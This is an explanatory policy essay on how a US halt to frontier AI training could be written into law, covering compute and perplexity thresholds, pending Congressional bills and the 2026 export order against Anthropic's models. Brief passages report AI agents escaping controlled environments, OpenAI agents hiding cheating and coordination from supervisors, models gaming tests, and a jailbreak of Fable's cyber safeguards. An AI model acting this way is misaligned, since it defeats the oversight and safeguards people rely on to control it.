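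Limits on training would not prevent heavy inference, in which a user gets better results by letting a model work longer. *The Closing Window* notes that a dangerous amount of inference might need a large cluster of chips, which inspectors would already be watching. But training and inference are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer then uses the best attempts to improve it.

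### Measured capability

A law could directly forbid the AI capabilities people fear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. In their short summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as an AI system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

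The bill's wording may change. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

Taken literally, the definition could cover models already on sale. The leading models of late 2026 write software, find security flaws, converse fluently and prove new mathematical theorems. They match or exceed an average adult on a broad range of tasks, but still fall short of the best specialists in some fields. The summary doesn't specify which humans to compare against, how broad the range must be, or what test would settle it. Scher and colleagues use a much narrower definition, "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and treat human-level AI as an earlier stage. The word "match" in the Act would cover both stages.

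A court might well resist the literal reading, because judges usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. The bill would also pause advanced AI development temporarily, until a new regulator had written rules. If the best current models already counted as superintelligent, the permanent ban would apply to them and their successors, and the temporary pause would cover very little. But a company might not want to rely on this argument, since its staff could face prison if a court disagreed.

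Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" would help a little. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that describes the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. But under the summary, a new agency would supervise the removal of abilities like subverting shutdown commands. Deciding whether a system "surpasses" human intelligence would also still require a human benchmark.

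Without the clause about easy modification, a developer could leave out the last stage of training and call the model harmless. But what counts as easy depends on what people know how to do, so a newly published fine-tuning technique could make a legal model illegal even though its owner had changed nothing.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, so a company could not be sure before a run whether the result would be legal. A regulator could require tests on partly trained versions and stop a run when the scores got too high. Those tests would detect gradual improvement, but not abilities that appeared later, when the developer added reinforcement learning or tools. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, according to UA.News'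 *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but such an assessment would be a forecast. Nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to rely on simulations, which the model might recognise.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text that it did not train on. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

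L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perfect prediction would score 0, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki does not know what they will be.

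Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They had in mind standards agreed between companies, but a statute could use the same measure.

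Perplexity improves with better methods as well as larger training runs, so a limit on it would not erode in the way a compute threshold does. A developer can also watch the score during pre-training and stop before it reaches the limit.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the data from OpenAI, but objected to using perplexity alone as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

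| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A score limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. This mismatch persisted. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

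Kaplan also worries that companies would game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in unintended ways. Gaming the measure might be fairly easy, because a company near the limit could make its score look worse by holding back some kinds of text, such as code, until a later stage of training.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could compare one of its models with OpenAI's only because it used the same test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. A regulator could partly address this by keeping its own secret test text and measuring prediction per byte instead of per token. Even then, scores could not fall to zero, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and Pachocki expects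 small improvements near the unknown floor to bring larger gains in ability. A limit set slightly too low in that region could allow much more ability than intended.

Perplexity therefore looks more useful as a second trigger than as a replacement for compute. Kaplan suggests alternatives including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally. These mostly apply once a model exists, so they suit a law on using models better than a law on training them.

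### AI systems that build their successors

A law could forbid a particular activity, whatever the size of the training run. The obvious candidate is using AI systems to build more capable ones, because development might then go faster than people could check it. A regulator would need access to the company's internal work to find out whether people or AI systems chose the experiments, wrote the training code and approved the results. The regulator could check this while the work was going on, and better algorithms would not make the rule obsolete.

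Automated AI development is hard to ban because automation is a matter of degree. OpenAI describes the extreme case as fully automated development with no human oversight, but also discloses that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a critic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. A company could evade a ban on complete automation by having an employee approve each step without reading it. A ban on any AI help would take away the coding tools that engineers use every day. If the law allowed AI to lead up to half of the tasks, companies could redefine the tasks to stay under the limit.

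Amodei has instead proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, Diario TI reports. This is easier to check because it involves dates, though someone would still have to decide what "much more capable" meant. A regulator would also have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them, because an AI system doing research is performing inference.

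### Company size

Revenue and spending are easy to check because companies already keep accounts. The FRONTIER Act uses both in addition to compute. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

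These tests exempt small companies from the heaviest paperwork, which is reasonable in a law about reporting and audits, but they would work badly in a moratorium. A start-up that had spent $3 billion of investors' money on development but sold nothing would not count as large. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will also be able to build what only the largest companies can build now. And a law that relied on company size alone would stop a big company from training even a harmless model.

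### Limits on research

None of the limits on compute or capability would stop researchers from getting more out of the training that remains legal. As a small example, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during its six-week delay, and Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

The longer a halt lasts, the less compute is needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, it drops by a factor of about 1.7 in six months and 243 in five years. If it falls 10-fold a year, those factors are about 3.2 and 100,000. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

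Even at the 3-fold rate, Scher and colleagues argue, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and monitoring people's home computers would be impractical and wrong. A breakthrough could also arrive with little warning, or a new approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods. They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable, such as work on better training algorithms. They would also restrict research that makes the agreement harder to verify, which could include ways of spreading one training run across many small sites. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal. In runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

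Scher and colleagues hope that these limits would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the limits might have to be fairly broad within it. Even that may be optimistic, because a better training algorithm developed for weather forecasting may also work on language models. Safety research can also advance language models. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also helped make chatbots commercially useful. Officials would often have to decide whether a project was legal before anyone knew its results.

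Restrictions on researchers also depend on humans doing most of the research. *The Closing Window* warns that these restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research instead, and METR's findings suggest that AI systems have already begun to do so at Anthropic.

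## What a statute would contain, and the bills proposed so far

A moratorium statute must define the forbidden training, put someone in charge of enforcing the halt, set penalties, and specify when the halt ends. Several bills in the US Congress address parts of this. The most ambitious, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would halt training of the most capable models across the industry.

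### Congress's power to act

Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it. For AI, the obvious one is commerce among the states and with foreign countries, because AI companies sell access to their models across state lines and buy much of their hardware abroad. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would require safety plans and audits, relies on this power throughout. For example, it covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce".

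A harder case is a model that a company trains in one state, keeps on its own computers and never sells, but Congress could probably forbid that too. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for their own use, because home growing, added up across the country, affects a national market. Training a frontier model is much more clearly an economic activity than growing a few plants, because it costs so much.

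The Supreme Court has been stricter when Congress regulates conduct that isn't economic. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal law against carrying guns near schools. Limits on unpaid academic research into better training methods would be harder to defend on this ground than limits on large training runs.

### The parts of a moratorium statute

A complete statute would have about eight working parts:

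- a prohibition, which describes the forbidden activity and says when the rule takes effect
- the people it covers, who might include individuals, universities and the government as well as companies
- an agency to run it
- inspection powers, such as access to data centres, records and staff
- exemptions, perhaps for safety research or for repairing models already in use
- penalties
- review in court, including whether the halt continues while a judge considers a challenge
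- an end, which might be a date, a condition or an official's decision

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on other advanced models, and a licensing system to replace the moratorium.

The ban would apply to developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. A system now qualifies if it exceeds human performance in most domains, rather than matching it in a broad range, or if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

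The moratorium would start as soon as the bill became law. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. A cautious department could therefore refuse applications and keep much of the halt in place after the moratorium formally ended.

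The department would monitor frontier models from the start of development and inspect powerful ones before release. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a model means deleting its weights, which works only if the department finds every copy.

Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could get up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. Recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and taking it anyway, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to build superintelligence. A company could also lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets involved, according to Tom's Guide. Sanders and Casar also want a "corporate death penalty",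 which would force the company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Penalties this heavy could deter even a very rich company that expected inspectors to miss most violations. But they may be hard to use, because a prosecutor might hesitate to dissolve a company that hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on, and executives would know this. Large fines might be a more believable threat for anything short of deliberate defiance.

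Finally, the department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, though the domestic moratorium would not depend on them. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

### What the Act leaves unclear

In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders and Casar promise to pause "advanced AI development" without explaining what development includes. A company that finds a security flaw in a chatbot it already sells, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, may need to train the model further to fix it. If that training counts as development, the pause would stop companies from making existing models safer. If it doesn't, companies might present ordinary improvements as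 repairs, and the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress could continue.

The condition for ending the pause is also risky, because politicians who support or oppose the pause would control whether the department met it. A president who wanted the pause to last could be slow to nominate officials, or the Senate could refuse to confirm them. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, largely because Republican senators objected to the bureau's structure. A similar dispute over the AI department could turn a moratorium meant to be short into something close to a ban.

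A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by staffing the department within months and issuing a few permissive rules. According to the press release, the rules must "ensure safe and secure development", so opponents could sue, but a court would have to decide how much safety that requires. If the court threw out the rules, it would also have to decide whether the pause resumed.

The press release gives no deadline for setting up the department and no fallback date for ending the pause. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, gives officials 180 days to write its main regulations. Sanders and Casar could fix the worst of this problem by having the pause expire after, say, two years unless Congress renewed it.

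The scope of the Act also depends heavily on its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the bill bans AI systems that display them. Taken literally, this could cover today's leading models. Axios reports, for example, that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination from the people supervising them. The sponsors' summary seems milder because it has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But that agency would not exist when the law took effect, and developers may not know how to remove a general ability such as deception. If Casar's description is right, the rule on precursors would affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence.

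It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the government itself. According to the press release, "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, though "entity" might. Exempting the military would seriously weaken the ban, because a superintelligence that escaped from a defence laboratory would be just as dangerous as one from a company.

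### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes a much narrower power to stop AI development. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

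1. It provides help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
2. It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out falls in share prices and gradual harms such as widespread unemployment. Risks from the federal government's lawful activities don't count either.

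The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is less strict than "imminent" sounds, because a risk can be present now even if the harm is years away. The secretary would therefore have a lot of room to stop a model, but no obligation to do so, because the bill provides only that the secretary "may" issue an order.

In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The order would take effect when the company received it and last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the company asked on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to replace the provisional order with a final one.

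A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the court decided otherwise. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could get up to ten years in prison.

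The orders would be harder to evade than the bill's general compute threshold. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. That would stop a company from using distillation to rebuild a suspended model at a smaller size.

A secretary could perhaps use these orders to impose a general moratorium by serving one on every leading developer at the same time, but each order would need its own finding about a particular model. A company could also argue that the orders do not cover a model still in its first training run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model. A moratorium would need clearer wording, such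 as a rule against starting any run that the developer expects to exceed the limit.

The bill would also limit federal power by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would authorise such action only if they expressly referred to this section. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and later wanted an agency to enforce a moratorium on the same ground, the later law would have to contain that reference.

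### Bills on shutdown, testing and construction

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Mandiner described as giving the US government a right to switch AI off, deals with systems that already exist. A shutdown power can end an incident in progress, but by itself it doesn't stop the developer from training a successor, and it does little about copies of the weights that have already been stolen.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, focuses on testing. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The minimum for a full year would be $365 million, which a leading developer could afford. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations and lists the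 "adverse AI incidents" it covers, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". This list is broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk because it includes significant damage to civil liberties and does not require anyone to be hurt.

The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill could therefore give Congress evidence for or against a moratorium, but would not itself impose a general halt.

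The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of data centres used for AI "at scale". It would also cover any site, whatever its purpose, that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks.

An existing site barely above the bill's size limit could train a model that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid. If each H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. At half their peak speed, they would do 10^25 operations in less than three weeks.

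S. 4214 would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fines or prison terms. The construction halt would end only when Congress passed a law that expressly ended it and met a long list of conditions. These include federal approval of AI products before release, protection for workers, and data centres that do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. The list would have little legal force, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by ordinary legislation without meeting any of the conditions. It mainly serves to show voters and companies what Sanders wants in return for ending the halt.

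The bill would also ban US exports of chips and computers to any country without comparable laws, if the hardware is for use in AI data centres or large-scale training. Probably no country has laws that meet all the bill's conditions, so at first the ban might apply to the whole world.

| Bill | What it could stop | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; development of systems trained on at least 10^25 operations | The law taking effect, with no finding about a particular model | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until the department has staff and rules |
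| FRONTIER Act | One company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model | The commerce secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| S. 2938 | No general halt; it compels developers to have models tested | A model exceeding 10^26 operations | While the testing programme applies |
| S. 4214 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | The law taking effect | Until Congress passes another law |

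### Support and prospects

Some people inside the industry support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These supporters want much more than the tools for slowing down requested in "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

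Even some groups that worry about superintelligence think the Act goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the problem seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

Conservative critics object more to the new department. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous, but argues that the federal government manages complicated institutions badly, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak. It concedes that these examples don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its stronger objection is that officials who decide which models may proceed could favour companies friendly to the president.

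None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Tom's Guide describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as still in committee. Legisletter's last listed action for S. 2938 is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and S. 4214 went to the same committee in March 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

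The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victories in November improve its chances of getting a hearing, but probably not of becoming law soon. Its sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September he repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

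Narrower bills look more promising. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor, and the Democrat Lori Trahan is already reworking it. A general moratorium on training will probably have to wait for a president who supports one, or for an incident bad enough that two-thirds of both chambers would vote for one.

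## What a US president could order under existing law

To halt frontier training, a president would need authority from an existing statute. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, mainly because Congress had given him no such power. The statutes a president would most likely use against AI companies were written to deal with trade, emergencies and military supplies, not AI training. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used one of them against Anthropic, and the company's two most capable models went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

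### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable was on general sale and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

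The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to it, even inside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained the same day. Its older models stayed available.

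The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. It later repeated the exercise on older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that every one it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, cutting off Fable alone did little for security.

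On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable until Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. DW reports that the company also agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government thus secured commitments on future models that it would have struggled to demand under export law alone.

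### How an export letter can switch off a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. It usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The bureau has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China.

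These letters are also subject to fewer checks inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place before the Anthropic letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

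The letter applied to transfers inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. Giving a controlled design to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to France. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

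This theory works best for a model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so giving them to a foreigner looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. But Fable's customers never received the weights; they only sent requests and got answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, because the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access does not count. The law firm Mayer Brown makes a similar point in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing three advisory opinions in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

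The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers for distillation, so access can reveal much of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

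Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyber weapon might be technology, and a foreign user would plainly have received it. But this would justify controlling only dangerous answers. To defend a complete cut-off, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the factual point in dispute.

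The letter's breadth was another problem. It applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians, yet one of its two legal grounds was a regulation meant to keep items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section seems a better fit, but it still requires an export.

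A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable and sued the government on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to throw out the order. The order was lifted a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. The government's legal theory is weak in places, but no judge has rejected it, and Commerce could use it again.

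A second letter might have less effect, however. The worldwide shutdown happened because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. A developer that can check citizenship could obey the same order by cutting off every foreign customer, which would hurt its business but leave a dangerous model on the American market.

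Export law gives the government even less control over training. A company that trains a model in Virginia, with American staff and its own chips, exports nothing. The June letter also mentioned "in-country" transfers, but in export law this means transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could make training harder by requiring licences for foreign employees who handle weights or unpublished methods. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic would need to address the government's security concerns. A company could still continue more slowly with citizens and permanent residents. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos controls within two weeks.

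### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the basis of most American sanctions. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

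Foreign spies stealing model weights might qualify as the threat. The property requirement is harder to meet. The Japanese company SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, for example, but a stake in a company does not usually count as an interest in its computers, and a court might well refuse to treat a domestic training run as a foreign transaction. It would be easier to stop a foreign company from renting American data centres to train its own model.

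IEEPA is in one way better suited than export law to restricting the release of AI models, because the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and photographs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A chatbot's answers look a lot like informational materials, as Legion argued in its complaint. The exception would protect training less, because training need not send any information across a border.

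In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling makes it riskier for a president to stretch the Act's general words to cover AI training, but it does not affect the powers that Congress spelled out, including the power to prohibit imports.

A president could therefore try to restrict training by stopping the supply of chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and the exception for informational materials does not cover hardware. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 also lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after the Commerce Department investigates. Either measure would slow the growth of American computing power but would not affect the millions of chips already in American data centres, which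 are enough for many frontier training runs.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to what a moratorium needs, because it applies to purely domestic business. It lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as far as seems necessary "to promote the national defense". A training run uses all three, in the form of chips, cloud computing and data centres.

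The Truman administration used this power to forbid things as well as to order them. In October 1950 it banned the construction of bowling alleys and other places of amusement to save building materials for rearmament. A president today might reserve the largest computing clusters for military work or cyber defence, which would leave much less computing power for training new models.

But the bowling alley order freed up materials that the military wanted. A president trying to stop AI development would have to argue that preventing a dangerous model promotes national defence in itself, even if the chips stood idle. That argument has some basis, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, but it is far from the Act's usual purpose of getting things made and delivered. Since 1953 the Act has also limited control over the civilian market. The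 president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. It would be hard to make that finding honestly about chips the military did not intend to use.

So far, the US government has used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI companies and to threaten one of them, but not to halt development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's restrictions on military use.

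Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. Congress has to keep extending them, and it has let them lapse before, including in 1990 during the build-up to the Gulf War. An order to reserve computing clusters would be valid only while an extension was in force, so the halt could end if Congress missed a deadline.

Section 708 of the Act has no expiry date and may be more useful. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. A president could try the same for a joint pause, which would deal with much of the antitrust risk that makes such a pause hard to agree on. The attorney general would first have to find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade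 Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The current chair has compared an antitrust exemption for AI companies to "moat-digging", so this administration seems unlikely to try this. The companies would also have to want to stop, because section 708 does not require anyone to join.

### Government contracts

The government can also refuse to buy from companies that displease it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude, notably for fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. In a social media post, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

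The courts have split over the label. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, in a separate case about a different procurement rule, a divided appeals court in Washington held that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

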